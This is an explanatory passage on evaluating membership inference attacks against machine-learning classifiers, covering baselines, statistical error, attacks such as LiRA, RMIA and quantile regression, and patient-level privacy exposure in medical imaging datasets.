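For plain accuracy, chance is 50% only when the test set has equal numbers of members and non-members. If 80% are members, always answering "member" scores 80%, so an attack with 75% accuracy does worse than a constant guess. Aubinais and colleagues therefore use the larger group's share as the baseline when both kinds of error count equally.

The two definitions of membership advantage also give different results when the groups are unequal in size. If 80% of the examples are members, always guessing "member" has a TPR and an FPR of 100%, so TPR minus FPR is correctly zero. But the accuracy is 80%, so twice the accuracy minus one is 0.6, which looks like serious leakage.

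A score reliably below 50% also indicates leakage. An attack that is right 40% of the time on a balanced test becomes right 60% of the time if the attacker reverses every answer. Humphries and colleagues saw negative advantages in the gender experiment when at least three-quarters of the training records were men. Women's incomes were easier to predict, so the non-members, half of whom were women, tended to have lower losses than the members. Because the attack labeled low-loss records as members, it was wrong more often than right.

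Unlearning can also leave forgotten records with higher losses than non-members, as SCRUB did with the CIFAR-10 images. *Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network* (2021) therefore treats attack accuracy far from 50% in either direction as a bad sign. The later version of SCRUB in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* picks the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to the fully unlearned model's error on similar validation records.

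The attacker must be able to tell that the answers need reversing. A tester who looks at the final score and then keeps or reverses the answers, whichever scores higher, will never report less than 50%, even for random guesses. The tester should make that choice using separate records, such as the attack-training set.

### How far luck can move the score

Even blind guessing rarely scores exactly 50%. Each guess is right with probability 0.5 and has a variance of 0.25, so the accuracy over n independent guesses has a standard error of √(0.25/n). About 95% of the time, the accuracy will be within 1.96 standard errors of 50%.

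| Test records | Standard error | 95% range for blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43.1% to 56.9% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 47.8% to 52.2% |
| 20,000 | 0.35 points | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| 200,000 | 0.11 points | 49.8% to 50.2% |

With 2,000 test records, a score of 51.5% is consistent with no leakage, and an attack that scores 50% could have a true accuracy of 52%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many records, which is a problem for hospitals that can set aside only a few hundred patients' records.

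*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) shows this kind of variation in a test of synthetic data. It scored each attack on 299 members and 299 non-members, few enough that blind guessing could miss 50% by 4 points either way. The researchers repeated the evaluation with twenty different splits of the same records. The attack they selected had an average AUC of 0.498 and a balanced accuracy of 50.4%. Another attack reached an AUC of 0.548 on one split but averaged 0.492 over all twenty, so someone who ran only that split might have reported a leak. The twenty repeats are not independent tests, since they reuse the same people and the same synthetic dataset.

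Trying many attacks creates a similar risk. If a tester runs twenty useless attacks, on average one will fall outside the 95% range by luck. Again, choosing the attack on separate records avoids this.

The formula accounts only for random variation in which records end up in the test. Retraining the model could produce one that leaks more or less, and a test on a single model cannot measure that variation. The theoretical limits describe a training procedure across many possible datasets. Aubinais and colleagues point out that for a fixed training set, the best possible attack is always perfect, because one possible attack is a correct list of the members. Real attackers do not have that list, so the useful question is how much the training procedure reveals to someone who starts without it.

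### What a failed attack leaves open

If the test is fair and an attack scores above chance by more than luck can explain, the model leaks membership information. One such attack is enough, because the best possible attack must do at least as well. A score at chance shows only that this attack failed, and as Aubinais and colleagues write, "The failure of specific attacks does not guarantee that others will not succeed".

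An attack can fail because it uses the right information in the wrong way. Suppose half the members have unusually low losses and the other half unusually high ones, with all the non-members in between. Ranking records by loss gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, but an attacker who labeled both extremes as members would classify every record correctly.

Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mace*, try to avoid this weakness when testing generative models. They choose one kind of output, such as the distance to the nearest synthetic record, and estimate its distribution among members and among non-members. They then use the overlap between the two distributions to estimate the advantage of the best attacker who sees only that output. This estimate covers every attack based on the chosen output, but an attacker who observes something else may do better.

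*PEARL* (2026), a framework for evaluating synthetic data about students, describes its own nearest-neighbour attack more cautiously, as a screening test and "not proof against all attacks". When Carlini and colleagues introduced a stronger attack in 2021, they similarly warned that classifier training methods which had seemed private because they resisted earlier attacks might be vulnerable to the new one.

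## How do the strongest attacks judge each record?

The strongest attacks test whether a model's confidence is unusual for the particular record. A single loss threshold can't do this, because some records are easy whether or not the model was trained on them. A model might label a clear photograph of a truck with 98% confidence without having been trained on it. It might label a dark photograph of a half-hidden cat with 60% confidence if it wasn't trained on that photograph and 95% if it was.

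This is a serious problem for the loss-threshold attack, even though the attack beat chance on the CIFAR-10 model that Carlini and colleagues trained. The attack treats the photographs with the lowest losses as the most likely members, but only 48% of those in the lowest 1% were members. None of those in the highest 1% were. A high loss was good evidence that a photograph was not in the training data, but a very low loss often meant only that the photograph was easy to classify.

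To see how records differ, the researchers trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each photograph's loss in models trained on it with its loss in the other models. Some photographs had low losses either way. Others had high losses in models that had not seen them and very low losses in models that had, which makes their membership easy to detect. Still others had fairly high losses even in models trained on them.

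### A separate threshold for each record

One partial remedy is a separate threshold for each class. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2021) used shadow models to learn how members and non-members of each class usually score. Carlini and colleagues tried per-class thresholds and found no gain in balanced accuracy or in the share of members caught with few false alarms.

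Per-record calibration compares the target model's loss on a record with shadow models' losses on the same record. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019), as Carlini and colleagues describe it, uses shadow models trained with and without the record, and sets the record's threshold near the midpoint between the two groups' average losses. If those averages were 0.05 and 0.45, the threshold would be about 0.25. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses only models trained without the record, and measures how far the target's loss falls below their average. This takes less computation, because the attacker can train the shadow models before knowing which records to test.

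Both methods use averages and ignore the spread around them. A drop of 0.2 in a record's loss is strong evidence of membership if that loss barely changes from one model to the next, but little evidence if it often varies by that much.

### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) takes account of the spread as well. It rests on a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any chosen false-positive rate, the best test is based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the record was in the training data divided by its probability if the record was not. Nobody can calculate this ratio for a whole neural network, so LiRA calculates it for one number, the model's confidence on the record:

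1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the record and half without.
2. The attacker notes each shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the logits from the models trained with the record, and another to the rest.
4. The attacker converts the target's confidence to a logit, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

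A larger ratio is stronger evidence of membership. The attacker can use one threshold for all records because the ratio already accounts for each record's difficulty.

The attack uses logits because confidence cannot exceed 1 and often bunches just below it, so a normal distribution fits it badly. The logit spreads those values out, turning confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that logits were close to normally distributed, so the attacker only has to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each distribution.

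Suppose the target is 97% confident in the correct label for each of two photographs, which is a logit of 3.5. Both have a loss of about 0.03, so a loss threshold gives the same result for both. The table shows invented results from the shadow models.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits from models trained with it | mean 4, standard deviation 1 | mean 4, standard deviation 1 |
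| Logits from models trained without it | mean 1, standard deviation 1.5 | mean 3.8, standard deviation 1 |
| Likelihood ratio at 3.5 | 5.3 | 0.92 |

The height of a normal curve is proportional to (1/σ) × exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. For photograph A, this gives 0.88 for the first curve and 0.166 for the second, a ratio of about 5.3. In the membership game, where the coin is fair, photograph A would have an 84% chance of being a member. Photograph B would have a 48% chance, so the target's high confidence on it reveals almost nothing about whether it is a member.

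To test a new record with this full version of LiRA, called the online version, the attacker has to train new shadow models on data that includes the record. The offline version takes less compute because it uses only models trained without the record. It calculates how often such a model would be less confident than the target model, which is 95% of the time for photograph A and 38% for photograph B.

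Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline version was only slightly weaker than the online version. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 8.4%. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code and found the offline version much weaker than reported. They cite two other papers that also had difficulty reproducing the result.

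### How LiRA compared with earlier attacks in 2022

Carlini and colleagues presented LiRA at a conference in 2022 and compared it with earlier attacks on the same models. The attacks that needed shadow models used 256. The results predate the newer attacks described below, so they are now a historical benchmark.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
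|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Per-class thresholds (Song and Mittal) | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Per-record midpoint (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Per-record average (Watson and colleagues) | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% |
| Unusual records only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
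| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA performed best on every measure here. Among the older attacks, those that calibrated each record had lower balanced accuracy than the loss threshold but identified far more members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The clearest case is the attack of Long and colleagues, which in this test made confident guesses only about the 10% of records that least resembled any other. Its balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore close to chance, but it identified more members at that false-positive rate than any attack in the table except LiRA.

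Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's parts one at a time to see which mattered. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the loss threshold caught 0.0% of members, and per-record thresholds raised this to 1.7%. Using logits raised it to 1.9%, and fitting the normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each photograph raised it to 8.4%. Developers often train image models on such copies, so the target may have learned them too.

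The fitted curves help most with rare events. An attacker who counts outcomes among 256 shadow models can't aim for a false-positive rate below about 0.4%, but a curve can estimate lower rates because it extends beyond the observed values. Fitting the curve takes many models, though. LiRA improved little beyond 64 shadow models and got worse quickly below that. With fewer than 64, estimating one spread for all records worked better than estimating a separate spread for each.

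### RMIA: comparison with other records

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) for attackers who can train only one or two shadow models ("reference models" in their paper). RMIA makes up for having so few models by also comparing the record with many others from the same population.

The attacker first divides the target's confidence on the record, x, by the shadow models' average confidence on it. If these were 0.97 and 0.73, the result would be 1.33. The attacker does the same for a population record, z. If the target's confidence were 0.90 and the average 0.88, the result would be 1.02. The pairwise ratio compares the two:

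LR(x, z) = [target's confidence on x / average on x] ÷ [target's confidence on z / average on z].

Here it is about 1.3, so the target's confidence has risen more for x than for z. The attacker repeats this with many population records, and the membership score is the share for which the ratio is at least γ (gamma), a number of 1 or more. If γ is 1 and the attacker requires a score of 0.99, the false-positive rate should be about 1%, because a non-member comes from the same population and should rank in the top 1% about 1% of the time.

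Ideally, half of the shadow models used for each average would have trained on the record. If none did, RMIA scales the average up, since training on a record usually raises a model's confidence on it.

Comparing with other records helps because a target model may be more confident than its shadow models on every record, perhaps because it trained for longer. With LiRA, that extra confidence could look like a sign of membership. RMIA tests whether the rise in confidence on one record is large compared with the rise on others. This doesn't require a huge population sample. In one test on CIFAR-10, RMIA's AUC was 0.692 with 25,000 records and 0.683 with 2,500, though it fell to 0.587 with only 25.

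The next table shows the AUC that Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten target models. Half of the shadow models in online LiRA were trained on the record being tested, while the offline attacks used only shadow models trained without it.

| Shadow models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | not possible | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.640 | 0.701 |
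| 4 | 0.546 | 0.670 | 0.710 |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.717 |

With one shadow model, LiRA was barely better than guessing and worse than the loss threshold, which reached 0.582 without any shadow models. RMIA's advantage mostly disappeared when there was enough computing power to train 254 shadow models. Its online version then had an AUC of 0.723 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as LiRA's, and LiRA was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100.

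### Quantile regression: a threshold learned from non-members

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses no shadow models. The attacker collects records that were not in the training data and queries the target on each, which gives a score similar to LiRA's logit. The attacker then trains a separate model to predict how high that score is likely to go for a given kind of non-member record.

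If the attacker wants a false-positive rate of 1%, the separate model predicts the 99th percentile, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. This might be 2 for dark photographs of cats and 6 for clear photographs of trucks. A score of 3.5 would then count as evidence of membership for a cat photograph but not for a truck photograph.

The attacker trains the separate model with an uneven penalty called pinball loss. For the 99th percentile, each unit by which a prediction is too low adds 0.99 to the loss, and each unit too high adds 0.01. The average loss is therefore lowest when the true score exceeds the prediction only 1% of the time. Bertran and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an ideally trained model gives exactly the intended false-positive rate on average. The attacker needs the target's scores but doesn't need to know how the target is designed.

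Quantile regression did best on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 99.6% of its "member" guesses were correct, compared with 98.7% for LiRA with eight shadow models. With equal numbers of members and non-members, those figures imply that quantile regression caught about 28% of members and LiRA about 8%. LiRA did much better on CIFAR-10, where 93.7% of its "member" guesses were correct, compared with 64.5% for quantile regression. Bertran and colleagues suggest that 25,000 photographs were too few to train the separate model well.

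These attacks can require a lot of computing. Finding good settings raised the computing time for the ImageNet attack from 16 hours on graphics processors to 128. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) classes LiRA, RMIA and quantile regression as computationally demanding.

### Which attack leads depends on the attacker

Two evaluations from 2026 show how much the ranking depends on what the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues tested each attack twice, first choosing its thresholds from the target's true membership labels (audit mode) and then from shadow models (attack mode). The table gives balanced accuracy in audit mode, then in attack mode. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

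| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-class confidence thresholds | 66.2% / 60.7% | 81.9% / 80.3% | 62.9% / 56.0% |
| Quantile regression | 61.2% / 61.0% | 80.5% / 80.5% | 57.3% / 51.1% |
| RMIA | 56.5% / 53.6% | 75.3% / 74.3% | 60.6% / 60.3% |
| LiRA | 56.2% / 52.8% | 74.2% / 67.5% | 60.3% / 59.7% |

In audit mode, the simple per-class thresholds performed best on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues recommend quantile regression for attack mode because its accuracy usually changes little between the modes. But on ImageNet-100 its accuracy fell to 51.1%, close to chance, while RMIA reached 60.3% against the same kind of target.

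LiRA did poorly partly because it had only five shadow models, far fewer than the 64 it needs to work well. The CIFAR-100 target model was also heavily overfitted. It correctly classified nearly 100% of training photographs and 62% of new ones, which probably made simple thresholds look unusually good.

The ranking changed again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Chen and colleagues consider RMIA the best choice at that rate, and in audit mode on CIFAR-100 it identified the most members (9.4%). On CIFAR-10 it identified none, while LiRA identified 1.4%.

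The ranking of the attacks changed again for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new data. Against a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, quantile regression was right 72.6% of the time, RMIA 65.9%, LiRA 59.9% and the per-class confidence thresholds 58.2%.

In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) gave LiRA and RMIA 256 shadow models, then withheld information the attacker had relied on. They also tested their own white-box attack, ImpMIA, which needs the target's weights but no shadow models. It relies on a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, a trained network's weights are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from individual training records. The attacker calculates the contribution each candidate record could have made, then finds the coefficients for those contributions that best reproduce the network's weights. Members tend to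 receive larger coefficients.

The table gives the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.01% on CINIC-10, the larger relative of CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker does not know or have | LiRA | RMIA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 7.59% | 0.24% | 3.67% |
| The target's training settings | 5.81% | 0.92% | 3.67% |
| Non-members from the same source as the members | 3.73% | 0.28% | 3.28% |
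| The share of candidates that are members | 5.70% | 0.34% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 0.15% | 5.32% |

LiRA led when the attacker lacked at most one of the three, and ImpMIA led when all three were missing. Part of ImpMIA's rise in the last two rows may come from a larger pool of non-members. The researchers enlarged it from 25,000 to 55,000, so the same false-positive rate allowed five false positives instead of two. ImpMIA also works best when the candidates include most of the training data. In a CIFAR-10 test where the candidates included only a tenth of the training data, ImpMIA did about as well as LiRA.

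RMIA's results are harder to explain. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had reported that its online version identified 6.77% of members on CINIC-10 at the same false-positive rate, with almost the same number of shadow models. Golbari and colleagues trained their target models differently, and say that small mismatches in settings such as the learning rate schedule can severely weaken RMIA. On their models, a tester who ran only RMIA would have missed most of the members that LiRA identified.

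### A chance-level score is only as good as the attack

A model can look private simply because the attacks used to test it are weak. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) ran four existing white-box attacks on a small vision transformer, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The AUCs were between 0.495 and 0.534, so a developer who ran only these attacks might have called the model private. The LeakBoost attack reached an AUC of 0.811 on the same model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 11.8% of members, while none of the other four identified more than about 1%.

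LeakBoost starts with random noise and adjusts it until the model's internal activity resembles its response to the record. It then runs one of the four existing attacks on this artificial image instead of the record. That attack uses gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to reduce its loss. The attack had scored 0.534 on its own, so the large improvement came from changing its input. Kravchik Taub and colleagues did not test LiRA or RMIA, which might also have found the leak.

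A newer attack can be weaker than an older one. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, LeakBoost had an AUC of 0.530 on CIFAR-10, while an older attack reached 0.586. A chance-level score therefore means little unless the tester reports which attacks produced it, how many shadow models they had and how the thresholds were set.

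## Can an average at chance hide exposed individuals?

An attack can identify a few people with certainty and still score almost exactly 50%, because balanced accuracy averages over everyone in the test. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same balanced accuracy, since

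0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%.

An attack with near-chance average accuracy can still be a serious breach for one person in a thousand, if it can determine with certainty whether that person's data was in the training set. The same average is practically useless to an attacker when it comes from doing barely better than a coin flip on everybody.

A tester would almost never notice the excess of 0.05 percentage points. By the standard-error formula for blind guessing, the 95% margin is that small only when the test has (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0005)² records, or about 3.84 million. Even then, the score would exceed the margin only about half the time. To detect the attack 80% of the time, the tester would need about 7.8 million records, far more than the 60,000 in CIFAR-10.

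The AUC has the same weakness. If the attack ranks everyone else at random, its AUC is about 0.5005. Carlini and colleagues give about 51%, which seems to be a mistake. The AUC also averages over every false-positive rate, including rates above 50%, where the attack wrongly labels most non-members as members. Those rates have no practical use, but they account for more than half of a typical AUC.

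An average can also look alarming when the attack can't reliably identify any member. On Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the loss threshold beat chance overall, but its most confident "member" guesses were no better than a coin flip. They therefore call it a strong non-membership attack. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, so an attack that was reliable about members and poor on non-members could have the same score and do far more harm.

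### Counting only the confident guesses

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The tester raises the threshold until only that share of non-members passes it, then counts the members that still do. An attack at chance level has a TPR equal to the FPR. The imaginary attack that is certain about 0.1% of people would identify about 0.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is twice chance. At an FPR of 0.001%, it would identify about 0.1% of members, which is a hundred times chance. The loss threshold does no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

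Low false-positive rates are a common standard in computer security, and Carlini and colleagues argue that this standard suits privacy for similar reasons. An attacker who reliably exposes a few people in a sensitive dataset has succeeded, even if the attack does badly on everyone else. Someone using membership inference to extract training records can also tolerate missing some, but each false positive makes the results less useful.

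The drawback is that the result depends on very few non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 non-members allows one false alarm, so one or two unusual records determine the threshold. Even a threshold whose true FPR is exactly 0.1% would produce no false alarms in 37% of such tests and two or more in 26%. At an FPR of 0.001%, a tester needs 100,000 non-members to expect even one false alarm. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the full ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which makes the low rates visible and relies less on a single point.

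TPR at low FPR is still an average over people. A TPR of 8% could mean that the attack catches the same 8% of people each time the model is retrained, or that everyone has an 8% chance of being caught. Ye, Maddi and colleagues pointed out in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) that the usual membership game, which averages over members and non-members, can't support conclusions about the risk to an individual record.

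### Scoring each patient separately

A tester needs many models to measure one person's risk. The person's record is either in a given model's training set or not, so the attacker's guess about it is either right or wrong for that model. Knolle and colleagues therefore trained 200 target models for each of seven clinical datasets.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
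| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | Images of the back of the eye | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Photographs of skin conditions | 16,523 | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency-department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

Each model trained on a random half of the patients, so every patient was a member for 100 models and a non-member for the other 100. For each record, the researchers collected the models' confidence in the correct answer and converted it to logits, as LiRA does. They then calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logits from the models trained with the record ("in") and from those trained without it ("out"). If both sets of logits follow a normal distribution, the AUC for that record is

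AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. For photograph A in the earlier LiRA example, the means were 4 and 1 and the standard deviations 1 and 1.5, which gives Φ(1.66), or 0.95. Photograph B has an AUC of only 0.56.

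A patient's score is the highest AUC among that patient's records, because an attacker who determines the membership of one record has determined the patient's. For the same reason, the researchers kept each patient's records together when dividing the data. In early trials they divided it by record, which underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

Knolle and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect attack success, but an attacker can still be wrong at that level. If the two distributions have the same spread and the AUC is 0.95, an attacker using the best threshold would be right about the patient 88% of the time. A threshold that gave a false alarm in only 1% of models trained without the patient would detect the patient in half of the models trained with them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker would detect the patient in only 22% of those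 models.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Even with most images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the researchers estimate that repeating their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* notes that such tests are impractical for many uses because they need hundreds of shadow models, and proposes a way to find the most vulnerable records with less computation.

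### What the patient-level audit found

In aggregate, the attacks on Knolle and colleagues' models did little better than guessing, but the patient scores revealed a small group of highly vulnerable patients in every dataset. The researchers report that aggregate results do not reveal these patients even at an FPR of 0.01%. Knolle told Physics World that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning" (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*). The researchers had taken steps to prevent overfitting, and the models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

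The number of exposed patients depended heavily on the model. The table shows the results for the skin photographs in Fitzpatrick 17k. The researchers had no patient identifiers for these images, so they treated each one as a separate patient. The models are two convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, and a larger vision transformer trained at two image sizes.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share of patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
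|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | 0 |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

With about 16,500 images, these shares range from zero to roughly 1,650 people. Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity, which is how complex a pattern a model can learn. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the last and largest jump came from giving the same type of transformer more detailed images. The researchers also reused training settings chosen for the initial, smaller models, which may have made the larger ones leak more than necessary. The larger models were much better at diagnosing skin conditions, so a hospital would get better diagnoses in return for the added risk. On CheXpert, exposure also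 rose with model size, though less steeply, and the transformers were worse at diagnosis than the convolutional networks.

Exposure was also uneven between groups. Among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency-department records, the share from Black patients was 31% higher than in the whole dataset. The share from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, was 126% higher. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset, even though the models were trained to predict breast density and had no information about tumour findings. Most of the overrepresented groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset, but group size correlated only weakly to moderately with risk.

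Average-case attacks can also understate such differences. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared membership advantage across the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST. The gap between the most and least exposed digits was 4.9 percentage points with a separate threshold for each record, 2.5 points with one threshold for all records, and 1.2 points with one threshold per digit. The choice of threshold also changed the measured effect of differentially private training (DP-SGD). With one threshold for all records, DP-SGD appeared to widen the gap slightly, to 2.6 points. With a threshold for each record, it narrowed the gap to 3.5 points.

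In Knolle and colleagues' tests of differential privacy on electrocardiograms and mammograms, patient scores fell as the protection became stronger. At an epsilon of 1, however, some patients had a higher AUC than the guarantee should allow. The researchers had applied the guarantee to single records, but many patients had contributed several, so they recommend applying it to all of a patient's records together. Sampling error may also have pushed a few estimates over the limit.

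Partial electrocardiograms could be enough for an attack, as partial emergency-department records were. Some patients still had high scores when the attacker had only one of the 12 leads.

The researchers also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single existing model for comparison, so they didn't need to train shadow models or use a graphics processor. For each target, they used 25,000 images from its own dataset as members and 25,000 from the other dataset as non-members. The AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

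The two datasets come from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly detected which hospital an image came from. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this distribution shift and add that a real attacker would probably face one too. The scores therefore show that an attack that needs few resources can work on public models, but they don't show how much those models reveal about individual patients.

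### Could noise have created the exposed patients?

Each record's AUC is an estimate from 200 models, and each patient's score is the highest of several such estimates. The highest estimate tends to be too high, so some patients would look exposed even if nothing had leaked, especially those with many images.

Knolle and colleagues report that the standard error is small for every record. The standard Hanley-McNeil formula gives about 0.041 for a record with a true AUC of 0.5 and about 0.016 for one with an AUC of 0.95. (The version printed in their paper appears to contain a misprint.) A patient in EMBED has about 18 mammograms on average. If nothing leaked and the errors were independent, the highest of 18 estimates would typically be about 0.57, and even the highest of all 360,159 estimates would probably be below 0.7. Noise could therefore make a safe patient look slightly exposed, but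 it could not raise an AUC from 0.5 to 0.95, so it does not explain the near-perfect scores.

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested this by repeating the 200-model design on two sets of chest X-rays, with 10,500 patients from each. Their models were small classifiers trained on the outputs of existing image models, whose weights stayed fixed. When they assigned membership at random, so there was no real leakage to find, the 99th percentile of the patient scores was about 0.61. With the true membership, it was between 0.725 and 1.000, depending on the model.

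Scoring each patient by the maximum across their images distorted one conclusion. On CheXpert, the number of images a patient had seemed to explain 19% to 33% of the variation in patient scores. When Askari and Golnari used each patient's average score or one random image instead, it explained at most 4% for all but one of the models. Unusual features, such as rare findings or having few similar patients in the data, predicted risk better, though most of the variation remained unexplained. Patients whose age, sex or race was easier to read from the model's output were not more exposed, even though image models can often reveal these traits.

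The next table uses the study's results to compare average scores with individual exposure. It shows one run of each of four classifiers on CheXpert. Three use the outputs of RAD-DINO, an image model for radiology, and one uses those of BiomedCLIP, a more general biomedical model. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Classifier | Aggregate AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Patients with an AUC of 0.9 or more |
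|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, neural network, 5 epochs | 0.694 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, neural network, 30 epochs | 0.907 | 12.6% | 59.3% |

The linear classifier and the network trained for 5 epochs had the same aggregate AUC, but the network exposed twice as many patients. The TPR at low FPR was higher for the linear classifier, so a tester relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the network was safer. Training the network for 30 epochs instead of 5 exposed most of the patients without improving its diagnoses. RAD-DINO's own training data included CheXpert, so these results may not apply to other image models.

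In these experiments, a low average usually meant that few patients were highly exposed. Seven of Askari and Golnari's configurations had an aggregate AUC below 0.6, and in those at most 0.1% of patients, or about ten people, reached an AUC of 0.9. Knolle and colleagues found no patient at 0.95 or above with their smallest skin-image model. A few people can still be exposed when the average is near chance, so a tester has to score individuals to find out.

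### The same record can be safe in one dataset and exposed in another

A patient-level score can also be an average over datasets. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers usually estimate a record's risk by training models on many random samples of data, half of them with the record added. But a developer releases a model trained on one dataset, and the record may stand out more, or less, in that dataset than in most of the others.

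Guépin and colleagues compared this usual method with one that keeps the dataset fixed. They trained half of the models on the developer's exact dataset and the other half on the same dataset with the record in question replaced by another. Otherwise, the models differed only in the random numbers used in training. They classed a record as high-risk if its AUC on the fixed dataset was above 0.8, and counted how many of those records the usual method would miss.

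| Dataset and type of model | Records in the dataset | High-risk records missed |
|---|---|---|
| US census records, Synthpop generator | 1,000 | 94% |
| US census records, Baynet generator | 1,000 | 73% |
| UK census records, Synthpop generator | 1,000 | 94% |
| UK census records, Baynet generator | 1,000 | 67% |
| US census records, classifier | 2,000 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, classifier | 10,000 | 40% |

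Synthpop and Baynet are programs that generate synthetic data. For Synthpop on the US census records, the two methods' AUCs differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of records, and by as much as 0.26.

Despite these miss rates, the two methods gave almost the same average risk in a test of 500 of those records, with a mean AUC of 0.600 for the usual method and 0.601 on the fixed dataset. Guépin and colleagues argue that the usual score is roughly the average of a record's risks across many possible datasets, which would make it too high for some records and too low for others. The miss rates count only records that scored above 0.8 on the fixed dataset, and the usual score is likely to be too low for those. A developer who used the usual scores to decide which records needed protection would still miss most of the high-risk ones.

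The difference was much larger for an attacker who knew the whole training set except whether the target record was in it. On the fixed dataset, this knowledge raised the mean AUC from 0.601 to 0.792. When the dataset varied, an attacker with similar knowledge reached only 0.636. Few real attackers know that much, but differential privacy is designed to protect even against those who do.

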